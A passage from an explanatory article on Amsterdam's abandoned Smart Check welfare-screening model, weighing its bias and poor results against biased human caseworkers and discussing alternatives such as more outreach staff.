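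Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the project also meant returning to caseworkers, whose choices the city had found to be skewed against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

This reply is right that rejecting a model doesn't make selection fair, but it doesn't follow that the city should have kept this one. Smart Check led to more investigations, was no better at finding problems and had a skew of its own, so it offered applicants no benefit to offset the risks. A better threshold might have changed that, so the failure of one pilot is weak evidence against all such models. De Zwart's objection is one of principle and doesn't depend on the pilot's results.

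There are also options other than caseworkers or a model. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its data would also have gaps, since an agency knows little about people who never apply, but a mistake might lead only to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

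Amsterdam has ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants, according to Bodaar. It also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
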